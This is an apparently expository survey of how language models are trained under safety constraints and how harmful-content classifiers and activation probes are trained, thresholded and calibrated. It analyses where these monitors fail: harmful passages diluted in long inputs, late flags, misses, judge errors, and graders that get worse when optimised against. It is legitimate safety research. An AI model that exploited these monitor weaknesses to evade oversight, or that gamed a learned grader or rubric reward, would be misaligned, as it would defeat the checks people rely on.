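$$L_C = -\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_1 C(x,y_1)\big) - \log\sigma\big(s_2 C(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $y_1$ is the more harmful response of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an unsafe response and $-1$ for a safe one.

The first term is the pairwise logistic loss again, which can't set a zero point. The other two terms do, by pushing the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe ones below it. Suppose an unsafe response has a cost of 2 and a safe one a cost of $-1$. The loss is 0.489, including 0.049 from the first term. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but raises the total to 4.068, because the safe response now has a positive cost.

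Dai and colleagues started from a strict constraint, that $C(x,y) \le 0$ for every response the model might write. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le -d.$$

The limit $-d$ was 0 in the first round of training and $-3$ in the next two. The paper describes $d$ as controlling the probability of harmful responses, but it controls only the average cost across all responses.

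A Lagrangian turns the two goals into one objective,

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big)\Big].$$

For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $R - \lambda C$, so the gradient formula given earlier for expected rewards applies. After each step, training also adjusts the multiplier by

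$$\log\lambda \leftarrow \log\lambda + \rho\,\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d\big),$$

where $\rho$ is a step size. The penalty on harm grows while the average cost is over the limit and shrinks while it is under. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, this worked better than any of seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100.

Over three rounds, the share of responses that human annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to 2.45%. The drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone, because the researchers also added new prompts that had exposed weaknesses in the previous round's model. Later work, such as *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), applies the same average limit to direct preference training.

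### Safe responses that offset unsafe ones

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) give an example with two prompts in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. A model's response to the first prompt has a harm score of $-10$, and its response to the second has a harm score of $+5$. The average is $-2.5$, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

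The unsafe share can be far higher than half. If 99% of responses have a cost of $+0.1$ and the rest have a cost of $-10$, the average is still just below zero. Training also gradually stops penalizing the unsafe responses, because the multiplier shrinks for as long as the average stays under the limit. With an average of $-2.5$, a limit of zero, a multiplier of 1 and the first-round step size of 0.01, the multiplier shrinks by about 2.5% in one step.

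Peng and colleagues saw this in training. They chose prompts on which Alpaca-7B's average cost was already below zero but nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Safe RLHF did not improve safety further on these prompts. At the end of their training runs, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe under the average limit, compared with a few under their own method.

That method replaces the cost with $\max(C, 0)$, so a safe response counts as zero however safe it is. The objective becomes

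$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \Big[-\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C(x,y), 0)\big]\Big].$$

An average of numbers that are never negative is zero only if they are all zero, so requiring this average to be zero is equivalent to the strict constraint. In the two-prompt example, the penalised quantity is 2.5, whereas the ordinary average was $-2.5$.

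The algorithm scores a batch of sampled responses and splits it by the sign of the cost. Safe responses contribute only their reward term. Unsafe ones contribute the reward term minus $\lambda$ times the cost term, all divided by $1+\lambda$ to keep the two groups on the same scale. The split is necessary because these terms compare each response with the model's average response, and a response can be better than average and still unsafe. The multiplier $\lambda$ never decreases, and the researchers capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B.

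The table gives their results for Alpaca-7B. GPT-4o scored each response out of 10, and a score above 5 counted as safe. The PKU-SafeRLHF dataset also supplied the training prompts.

| Model | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4o, all prompts | Safe by GPT-4o, 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | 48% |
| Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | 81% |
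| Rectified penalty | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% | 94% |

Safe RLHF's average cost on these test prompts was −12.5, but 9.42% of its responses had a positive cost, which counts as unsafe. The rectified penalty lowered the average cost by only another 1.35 but cut the unsafe share by more than half, to 3.92%. Its average reward was also higher. None of the test sets measures over-refusal, so the penalty's effect on harmless requests is unknown.

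The comparison for Alpaca-7B used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had trained with their own settings and released. For Llama 3.2 3B, Peng and colleagues trained models with both methods themselves. The cost model classified 76.74% of answers as safe with Safe RLHF and 91.46% with the rectified penalty.

### Where the cost model puts zero

GPT-4o's overall figures are far lower than the cost model's, mostly because they cover different prompts. The cost model scored responses to the PKU-SafeRLHF test set, while about four fifths of the prompts in GPT-4o's overall figures came from other test sets. On the 100 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts alone, GPT-4o's figures are much closer to the cost model's. The remaining difference is almost 10 points for the Safe RLHF model, slightly more than sampling error would explain, and is within sampling error for the other two models. This is weak evidence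 that the cost model passes responses it should flag, and GPT-4o may be wrong instead.

Both models did worst on a set of prompts about everyday physical safety, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque. On this set, GPT-4o judged 22% of Safe RLHF's responses and 49% of the rectified model's responses safe. The cost model's training labels covered such advice only through a category for misinformation about ethics, laws and safety. Peng and colleagues didn't use the cost model on these other test sets because they doubted it would be accurate. A constraint on its scores therefore gives little assurance about kinds of harm that were rare in its training data.

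Even on familiar data, the sign of the cost doesn't always match the human safety label. Dai and colleagues report that the two agreed in 95.62% of test cases in the first round and about 85% in the later rounds. A model could therefore keep the cost of every response below zero and still write some that people would call unsafe. As with other learned graders, optimising hard against the score can also make it less accurate.

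Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the cost loss puts zero in the wrong place. With $k$ responses to a prompt there are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs but only $k$ safety labels, so on their account the ranking terms outweigh the labels and can push a safe response above zero. That argument counts each label once, but in the loss as Dai and colleagues wrote it, every pair adds two label terms and one ranking term. If each response's score can be adjusted freely, the ranking term in each pair pushes the score of the highest-scoring safe response up with a strength of at most ½. When that score is zero or more, the label term pushes it down with a strength of at least ½. The score therefore settles below zero, so the ranking terms alone can't explain why a safe response would score above zero.

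Their measurements are still a reason for caution. In one example, the Safe RLHF cost model flagged a response advising the user to call a locksmith. It passed only 94 of 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model, although a human expert confirmed at least 714 as safe. Peng and colleagues found that the released cost model passed 90.58% of such responses. The prompts differed, but a gap this large suggests that the two groups weren't using the same zero point.

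### Limits on the number or the size of violations

Some alternatives to an average limit restrict how many responses are unsafe, and others restrict how bad the unsafe ones are. The table compares three models that each write ten responses with the same average harm.

| Quantity | Ten at −2.5 | Nine at −5, one at +20 | Five at −10, five at +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
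| Share unsafe | 0% | 10% | 50% |
| Average of max(C, 0) | 0 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average of the worst fifth | −2.5 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

The second model has a smaller share of unsafe responses than the third, but its worst fifth of responses is more harmful on average. The rectified average combines how many responses are unsafe with how far each exceeds the limit, so one response at $+20$ adds as much as twenty at $+1$.

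A chance constraint, $P(C > 0) \le \alpha$, caps the share of responses that are unsafe but doesn't limit how severe the violations are. If the model writes its own responses, reinforcement learning can use the 0-or-1 safety verdict as a reward and get a gradient without smoothing it.

Supervised training on supplied text has no such route. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, wanted to fine-tune a model on a new task without losing its safety training. For each of a set of safe example responses, they measured the degradation $\Delta_i$, the rise in cross-entropy since before fine-tuning, and required that at most a share $\alpha$ of the examples exceed a threshold $\tau$. That share is a step function of the parameters, so they replaced it with a quantity that is never smaller:

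$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\big(1 + b(\Delta_i - \tau),\, 0\big) \le \alpha.$$

Meeting this condition guarantees the original one, and the new condition has a usable gradient. With the paper's settings, $\tau = 0.1$, $b = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, each term simplifies to $\max(10\Delta_i, 0)$. The constraint then limits average rectified degradation, the same kind of quantity that Peng and colleagues penalise. It is also much stricter than the original condition. Among 1,000 examples, a single one with a degradation of 5 reaches the limit, whereas the original condition would permit 50 violations.

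The constraint was tested by fine-tuning models on task data, half of which was harmful. On a sentiment task, ordinary fine-tuning raised the share of harmful responses from 35.0% to 54.6% for Qwen 3.5 4B, while the constraint held it at 34.0%. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 77.6% under the constraint because it had been 78.6% before fine-tuning. A limit on degradation preserves whatever safety the model already had. It also applies to the likelihood of supplied texts, so it doesn't directly count unsafe responses.

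**A limit on the worst cases.** Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For costs it can be written as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{t}\;\Big\{\, t + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C - t, 0)\big] \Big\}.$$

Requiring the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of responses to be at most zero limits both how many responses are unsafe and how unsafe they are. If more than a share $\alpha$ were unsafe, every response in the worst $\alpha$ would have a positive cost, so their average would be positive too. Within the worst $\alpha$, mildly safe responses can still offset unsafe ones.

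*Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the idea to the rewards of language models at a fixed $\alpha$. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution later. It derives a policy gradient in which a second network learns the threshold $t$. Responses in the tail are weighted by $1/\alpha$, so a small $\alpha$ makes the estimates depend on a few heavily weighted samples. The method maximises the tail reward instead of imposing a limit on it. It also computes the tail separately for each prompt and averages over prompts, so good results on some prompts can still compensate for bad results on others.

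**Dominance over a reference model.** *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares whole distributions of cost. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a share $q$ of a model's responses don't exceed. First-order stochastic dominance requires $Q_\theta(q) \le Q_{\text{ref}}(q)$ for every $q$, so the trained model exceeds any given cost no more often than the reference model does. This limits both the number of harmful responses and the size of the harm, but only relative to the reference model.

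Their training uses a looser condition,

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\theta(q),\, 0\big)\,dq \;\ge\; \kappa,$$

where the weights $w(q)$ can emphasise the costliest responses. After some further smoothing, this has a policy gradient. But the formula adds up improvements and ignores deteriorations. Suppose half of the reference model's responses cost $-1$ and half cost $+5$, and training changes these to $-21$ and $+8$. With equal weights the integral is 10, which meets the paper's setting of $\kappa = 10$, although the unsafe responses have become worse. The average cost has fallen by only 8.5, so the corresponding average limit would have rejected this model. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the condition guarantees a lower risk by at least $\kappa$ if no part of the distribution deteriorates, and they expect deteriorations to become negligible as training converges.

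In their experiments with Qwen2.5 3B, 93% of responses were safe under Safe RLHF and 92% under dominance with equal weights, by the cost model used in training. Putting all the weight on the highest-cost responses, as CVaR does, raised the share to 97%. That model had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF's even though fewer of its responses were unsafe, and its responses scored lower for helpfulness on the reward model.

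**A fixed penalty.** Pandit and colleagues drop the adjustable multiplier and maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda\,\max\big(\mathbb{E}[C] - d,\, 0\big),$$

where $d$ is now the limit itself. This resembles the rectified penalty, but the average is inside the maximum. With costs of $-10$ and $+5$ and a limit of zero, the penalty is zero. It limits neither the number nor the size of individual violations, and the researchers acknowledge that it enforces safety only in expectation. While the average exceeds the limit, the penalty's gradient is $\lambda$ times that of the average cost; otherwise it is zero.

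They prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$ if $\lambda \ge R_{\max}/\varepsilon$, where $R_{\max}$ bounds the size of the reward. This holds because the best policy's penalty can't exceed the extra reward it gains by breaking the limit. If rewards can be negative, that gain can be as large as $2R_{\max}$, so the minimum $\lambda$ doubles.

Their cost model matters more here than the penalty. It is a classifier trained only on safety labels, and its scores run from 0 to 1, so no response can have a large negative cost. A limit of 0.05 on the average score therefore means that fewer than 10% of responses can score above 0.5. In 1,172 comparisons for harmlessness, human judges preferred this method's responses 677 times and Safe RLHF's 455 times, but the experiment changed both the cost model and the penalty.

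### The case for averages

A strict constraint may have no solution. A language model normally gives every possible token some probability, so every harmful text has a nonzero chance of appearing unless the sampling method cuts off unlikely tokens. A cost model may also score every reasonable response to some prompt above zero. In the rectified version, no policy can bring $\mathbb{E}[\max(C,0)]$ below zero, so Slater's condition fails. This condition requires that some policy satisfy the limit with room to spare, and the standard theory of Lagrange multipliers relies on it. Peng and colleagues recognise the problem and treat their $\lambda$ as a growing penalty, not as a true multiplier.

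Average limits usually avoid the problem. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) show that the optimisation is simple when some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit. If the policy can be any distribution over responses, the penalised reward is concave in the policy and the average cost is linear. The best policy for a given multiplier $\lambda$ then has the same form as the one behind DPO, with $r - \lambda c$ as the reward. Its average cost never rises as $\lambda$ increases, so a binary search can find the right $\lambda$. Training a network is less predictable, and Pandit and colleagues attribute instability to the constant adjustment of $\lambda$. Developers can also make an average limit more cautious. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) tightens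 the limit during training and then puts the finished model through a safety test.

None of these advantages requires giving safe responses negative costs. The proof assumes only a bounded cost and a limit on its average, so it also applies when an unsafe response has a cost of 1 and a safe one has a cost of 0. The average cost is then the share of responses that are unsafe, and a limit of 1% has a solution whenever some policy keeps that share below 1%.

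Limiting the share of unsafe responses gives a weaker training signal. A barely unsafe response counts the same as a terrible one, and at a 1% rate a batch of 128 responses contains about one violation. Dai and colleagues found that using a safety classifier's raw output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using a cost model trained with their combined ranking and label loss. A developer could keep the graded cost to guide the updates and use the share of unsafe responses to decide when to relax the penalty.

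## What does the training loss of a harmful-content classifier leave out?

A harmful-content classifier learns by lowering an average loss over labelled texts. In use, it has to catch harmful texts while flagging almost no harmless ones, and it often has to decide before the text is finished. The usual loss includes neither the limit on false alarms nor the timing. A classifier can therefore have a low loss and still miss most harmful texts when its threshold is set to meet that limit.

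### From a score to a flag

The logistic loss pushes a classifier's score $z$ up for harmful texts and down for harmless ones, but it doesn't set the threshold for flagging a text. Raising that threshold lowers the false positive rate (the share of harmless texts flagged) and raises the false negative rate (the share of harmful texts missed).

Chat services need a very low false positive rate because nearly all their traffic is harmless. Suppose 100 conversations in a million are harmful. A false positive rate of 5% produces about 50,000 false alarms. A rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000, which is still about ten for every harmful conversation caught if the classifier catches all 100, and more if it misses some.

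With a limit of 0.1%, the threshold depends only on the highest-scoring thousandth of harmless texts, and these have little effect on the average loss. The table compares two invented classifiers on 10,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmless texts | 9,980 at −4, 20 at +3 | All at −2 |
| Scores of harmful texts | All at +2 | 900 at +1, 100 at −2 |
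| Average loss, equal weight per class | 0.076 | 0.311 |
| Harmful texts caught at 0.1% false positives | 0% | 90% |

The limit allows ten false alarms. Classifier A gives 20 harmless texts a score of +3, so its threshold can't be lower than 3, and every harmful text scores below that. Those 20 texts add only 0.003 to its loss. If the limit were 0.2%, A would catch every harmful text and would be the better classifier.

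Developers therefore set the threshold separately, after training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe a prototype from Anthropic that refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai because its designers had prioritized catching harmful content. For a later version, which covered chemical weapons, they tried many pairs of thresholds, one for prompts and one for responses. They kept the pair that caught the most harmful exchanges within set limits on false positives. For example, the false positive rate could rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

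This version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a net increase of 19. When the rules also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%.

### Smoothing the two error rates

Another approach is to put the error rates themselves into the loss. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Surgery for Language Model Activations*, wanted to detect undesirable text from a model's activations, its internal numerical states, and then edit those states. Like the 0-1 loss, the two error rates have no usable gradient, so the researchers replaced each hard decision with the predicted probability $\sigma(z)$:

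$$L = \frac{1}{N_0}\sum_{\text{harmless}} \sigma(z_i) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{N_1}\sum_{\text{harmful}} \big(1-\sigma(z_i)\big),$$

where $N_0$ and $N_1$ are the numbers of harmless and harmful texts. A larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on avoiding misses.

This loss lets developers choose how many false alarms are worth one miss, but it doesn't cap the rate of either. With $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.139 for classifier A and 0.449 for classifier B. Both terms are lower for A, so A has the lower loss for any choice of $\alpha$.

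The smoothing also weakens the correction of extreme mistakes. For a harmless text with a score of 6, the slope of the logistic loss is 0.998, while the slope of $\sigma(z)$ is 0.0025. Training on $\sigma(z)$ therefore does very little to lower the scores of the harmless texts that determine a strict threshold.

### One label, thousands of decisions

Chat services usually display a response while the model is still writing it. The classifier must decide after each token whether to stop the response, but the training label covers the whole exchange. Sharma and colleagues trained their response classifier to predict this label at every token, with the loss

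$$L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(y, p_t),$$

where $y$ is the label, $p_t$ is the prediction after $t$ tokens and $\ell$ is the logistic loss. (They also added a language-modelling term.)

Suppose two exchanges share a harmless opening, and only one later turns harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, point out that such a loss pushes the prediction towards 0.5 throughout the opening. That is a good forecast of how the exchange will end, but the system needs to judge the text so far, which is harmless.

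The system also needs a rule for combining token scores, and an average over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage. If ten consecutive tokens score +8 and the other 9,990 score −2, the mean is −1.99, so a threshold of zero doesn't flag the text. The highest average over any ten consecutive tokens is +8, which does exceed the threshold. Taking the highest single score would also catch the passage, but it would flag a harmless text with one stray token at +8 and the rest at −2. The highest ten-token average in that text is −1, which is below the threshold.

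Any rule based on the maximum token score is more likely to flag a harmless text the longer the text is. If each token of a harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, the rule would flag 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token texts and 59% of harmless 900,000-token texts.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's newer system changes both the scores and the loss. It uses a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations of the language model it monitors. The probe here is linear and produces a score $z_t$ at each token. Cunningham and colleagues average these scores over a sliding window of $M$ tokens,

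$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k},$$

and weight the loss at each position by how harmful the probe rates it:

$$L = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t\, \ell\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}.$$

They set $M = 16$ and $\tau = 1$. A smaller $\tau$ concentrates the weight on the highest scores, and a very large one weights all positions equally.

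The table shows the effect of the weights on two exchanges with 120 scored positions, leaving the smoothing aside.

| Exchange | Plain average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful: 100 positions at −4, then 20 at +4 | 3.35 | 0.025 |
| Harmless: 119 positions at −4, one at +4 | 0.051 | 3.86 |

In the harmful exchange, the probe correctly gives low scores to the harmless opening and high scores to the harmful ending. The plain average penalises the probe heavily for the low scores on the opening, but the weighted loss hardly does. In the harmless exchange, a single high score would stop the response, and the weighted loss is about 75 times the plain average.

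Cunningham and colleagues tested smoothing and weighting on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers tried to get information about weapons. They set every classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so a probe couldn't do better by flagging more. The probe with neither change let through more harmful answers than the others. Each change helped on its own, and the two together worked best. A smoothing window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones.

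They also compared the weighted loss with the 2025 system's loss, which used the highest prediction so far because a stopped response can't be restarted. This matches how the classifier works in use, but the gradient reaches only the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. Sharma and colleagues had therefore shifted to this loss gradually during training. It did worse than the smoothed, weighted loss whether it was used from the start or phased in.

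A small mismatch remains because the probe is trained with a sliding average but used with an exponential moving average, which gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number. Cunningham and colleagues did not try training with the exponential average.

In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier. The system then decides whether to flag those exchanges using a weighted average of the two scores. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in shadow deployment, meaning that it scored real traffic but its flags didn't block anything. It flagged 0.05% of queries.

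The paper contrasts this rate with the earlier 0.38%, which came from a small sample and a classifier for chemical weapons only. A closer comparison is the team's rebuilt version of the earlier design, which refused 0.073% of production traffic. Two intermediate designs refused less than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%, but the final system needs far less compute to run. The periods and the monitored models differed, so small differences between these rates mean little.

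Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the flag rate is a good approximate ceiling on the false positive rate. It doesn't measure misses, since nobody has labelled the traffic. It can also hide higher false positive rates among particular users. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though all of them refused 0.1% of WildChat.

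### The Gemini probes on long inputs

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained them with cross-entropy on one label per input, mostly using short inputs. The probes differ mainly in how they combine information from the tokens. Their attention probe computes

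$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_h \cdot y_j}\,(v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{\,q_h \cdot y_j}},$$

where $y_j$ is a processed version of the activation at token $j$. Each of the $H$ heads has a learned vector $v_h$ that scores the tokens and another, $q_h$, that sets how much each token counts. The result is a sum of weighted averages. The MultiMax probe replaces each softmax-weighted average with a hard maximum:

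$$f_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j\,(v_h \cdot y_j).$$

A weighted average can still give little weight to a short harmful passage in a long input. Suppose $q_h \cdot y_j$ is 5 higher for ten relevant tokens than for all the others. Those ten tokens get 60% of the weight in a 1,000-token input but 0.16% in a 900,000-token one.

Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise probe, which takes an attention-weighted average over every window of ten tokens and then uses the highest of these averages. The table gives error rates on long inputs, of which the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

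| Probe | Harmless inputs flagged | Harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, plain average | 0.5% | 99.13% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 87.88% |
| Attention in training, hard maximum in use | 43.97% | 0.0% |
| Hard maximum in training and use | 7.76% | 0.4% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 1.23% | 3.03% |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.17% | 1.34% |

On long inputs, the attention probe flagged no harmless inputs and missed most of the harmful ones, as expected from dilution, although the paper describes it as flagging too much. Switching to a hard maximum after training fixed the problem. Training directly on long inputs also fixed it, but took 22 times the training resources.

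These results are partly due to the thresholds. Kramár and colleagues chose each one to minimise a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data, weighting false alarms on ordinary harmless inputs at 50 and misses at 5. But the validation data contained only short inputs. The maximum of a set of scores tends to rise with the number of scores, so a threshold chosen on short inputs can be far too low for long ones.

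False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions that resemble attacks had a weight of only 2, and they had no influence on the threshold because the validation data contained no such questions. The selected probe flagged 6.71% of short questions of this kind, compared with 0.7% of ordinary short inputs. A security professional would therefore see many more false alarms than the average user.

Comparisons between systems also depend on these weights. The paper's combined test errors match a weight of 2 for misses, not the stated 5. With a weight of 5, the selected probe's error would be about 4.2% instead of 2.6%, and the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model prompted to do the same task, would be 3.1% instead of 2.0%.

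### Labelling parts of a conversation

Better labels can reduce the mismatch between exchange-level training and token-level decisions. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide each conversation into chunks, such as a request, an action or an explanation, and then work through a set of policy questions about each chunk. If the model's uncertain answers led to different verdicts, they left the chunk unlabelled and excluded it from both the training loss and the test results.

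Within each labelled chunk, they used the softmax-weighted loss from *Constitutional Classifiers++* but held the weights fixed when computing the gradient. Otherwise, training could lower the loss on a harmless chunk by raising its low scores, which would reduce the weight on a high score.

To see what the chunk labels contributed, they trained otherwise identical probes with one label per conversation. They measured detection at false positive rates up to 10%, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the results for the middle of three learning rates:

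| Training labels | Harmful requests | Harmful assistance | Whole conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per chunk | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.943 |
| One per conversation | 0.654 | 0.624 | 0.960 |

Classifiers trained on labels for whole conversations were slightly better at recognising that a conversation contained harm, but much worse at locating it. The same was true at the other learning rates.

The final probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks when its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations, and 65.0% when the limit was 1%. A variant with a different architecture caught more at the 5% limit (95.5%) but less at the 1% limit (57.3%), so the better choice depends on the limit. These figures don't show how the probe would perform at a limit of 0.1%.

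The probe can also flag a harmful conversation too late. Of 2,828 harmful test conversations, its first flag at the 5% setting came before the first harmful chunk in 279, during it in 1,586 and after it in 795. It never flagged the other 168. An evaluation with one verdict per conversation would count the 795 late flags as successes.

The false positive rate varied with the source of the data, even at the same threshold. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of harmless synthetic conversations, 6.9% of those from deployment and about 19% of those from one outside supplier, though the last figure is very uncertain. It flagged 0.56% of a separate set of ordinary coding sessions.

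Some of the recorded false alarms may be the judge's mistakes. The probe flagged 0.80% of chunks in entirely harmless conversations but 21.0% of the chunks labelled harmless in harmful conversations. When Alfano and colleagues inspected flagged chunks from the second group, many appeared to be harmful. Judge mistakes that make the probe look more accurate are harder to notice. The same judging procedure labelled the training and test data, so a probe that learns the judge's mistakes is scored as correct when it repeats them. Correcting the measured rates would require an estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

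### Are the probabilities reliable?

A classifier's output $\sigma(z)$ looks like the probability that a text is harmful. The classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the texts it gives a probability of 0.8 really are harmful. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) applied to guard models, language models trained to classify harmful content. It groups decisions into bins by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy:

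$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}(B_m) - \text{confidence}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of decisions in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. That early audit found guard models overconfident, and two studies from September 2026 found that the problem persists.

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on balanced samples from existing safety benchmarks. The average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.205 for the general models and 0.13 for the guards, excluding benchmarks that overlapped with a guard's training data. Good calibration didn't prevent errors. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items. ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. Among the five general models Hu ranked, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest ECE but missed 54% of harmful items.

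Temperature scaling corrects probabilities by dividing every score by a constant $T$, fitted on separate data. With $T = 4$, the probability for a score of 4 falls from 0.98 to 0.73. Hu found that this reduced the general models' ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision, because it preserves the order of the scores and leaves zero at zero. It also makes no difference to a system whose developers set the threshold from a false positive limit, because preserving the order keeps the same texts above the threshold.

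Calibration does matter if developers fix the threshold in advance, for instance at a probability of 0.5. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared guard models on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts. Qwen3Guard 8B was better than the paper's own model at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones (89.8 against 84.5 out of 100, averaged over thresholds). But at the 0.5 threshold, its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, was lower (68.9 against 77.6).

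Lek and colleagues attribute overconfidence partly to training on a single output token, "safe" or "unsafe", which lets a model rely on a few suspicious words. Their model instead compares how well each label explains the whole text. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.0875, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. The models also differ in base model and training data, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the training objective caused the lower error.

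A classifier's calibration depends on how common harmful texts are in the data. Suppose a classifier is calibrated on data in which half the texts are harmful, and it gives a text a 90% probability of being harmful. If only one text in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, and the texts within each class are otherwise similar to the calibration data, the correct probability for that text is about 0.9%.

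The best choice of model also depends on how common harmful content is and how bad each kind of error is. In Hu's tests, OLMo 2 7B flagged 9.8% of harmless items and missed 54.1% of harmful ones, while Qwen2.5 32B flagged 18.6% and missed 8.7%. At these rates, if both errors are equally bad, OLMo is the better choice when less than about 16% of the content is harmful. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, OLMo is better only below about 2%.

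ECE also averages over all decisions, while a strict threshold depends on very few of them. If a system flags one text in 1,000, the flagged texts can add at most 0.001 to the ECE, even if every flag is wrong. Lek and colleagues therefore also counted wrong decisions made with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard made substantially more of these than their own model, although it ranked harmful texts above harmless ones better than any other guard they tested.

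## Can "follows the rules" be turned into a training signal?

Yes, but the resulting reward depends on how developers combine the rules and on what does the grading. Developers usually split the written policy into statements that are true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "does not criticise the user". Researchers call this list a rubric or a checklist. A program or a language model grades the response on each statement, and a formula combines the grades into one reward. Reinforcement learning can use this reward without differentiating it.

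### Three ways to combine ten grades

| Grades on ten rules | Mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

Both responses have the same mean, although the first plainly breaks a rule. For the second response, the right formula depends on what a grade of 0.9 means. If it is the probability that the response kept the rule, and the ten outcomes are independent, the product gives the probability that it kept them all. Without independence, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9, so taking the minimum grade gives the most optimistic estimate. If 0.9 means "kept, with a trivial lapse", the product is too harsh, and gets harsher with every rule developers add.

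The weighted mean is the most common choice, and it lets easy rules make up for hard ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of medical advice, explains this through the expected reward. If a model satisfies criterion $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected reward under a weighted mean is

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

so each criterion pays a fixed rate however hard it is to satisfy. A reminder to stay hydrated can pay as much as a correct decision about emergency care. Under a product of independent criteria, the rate for one criterion is the product of the other probabilities. With probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, improving the hard criterion pays 0.81 per unit and improving an easy one pays 0.18.

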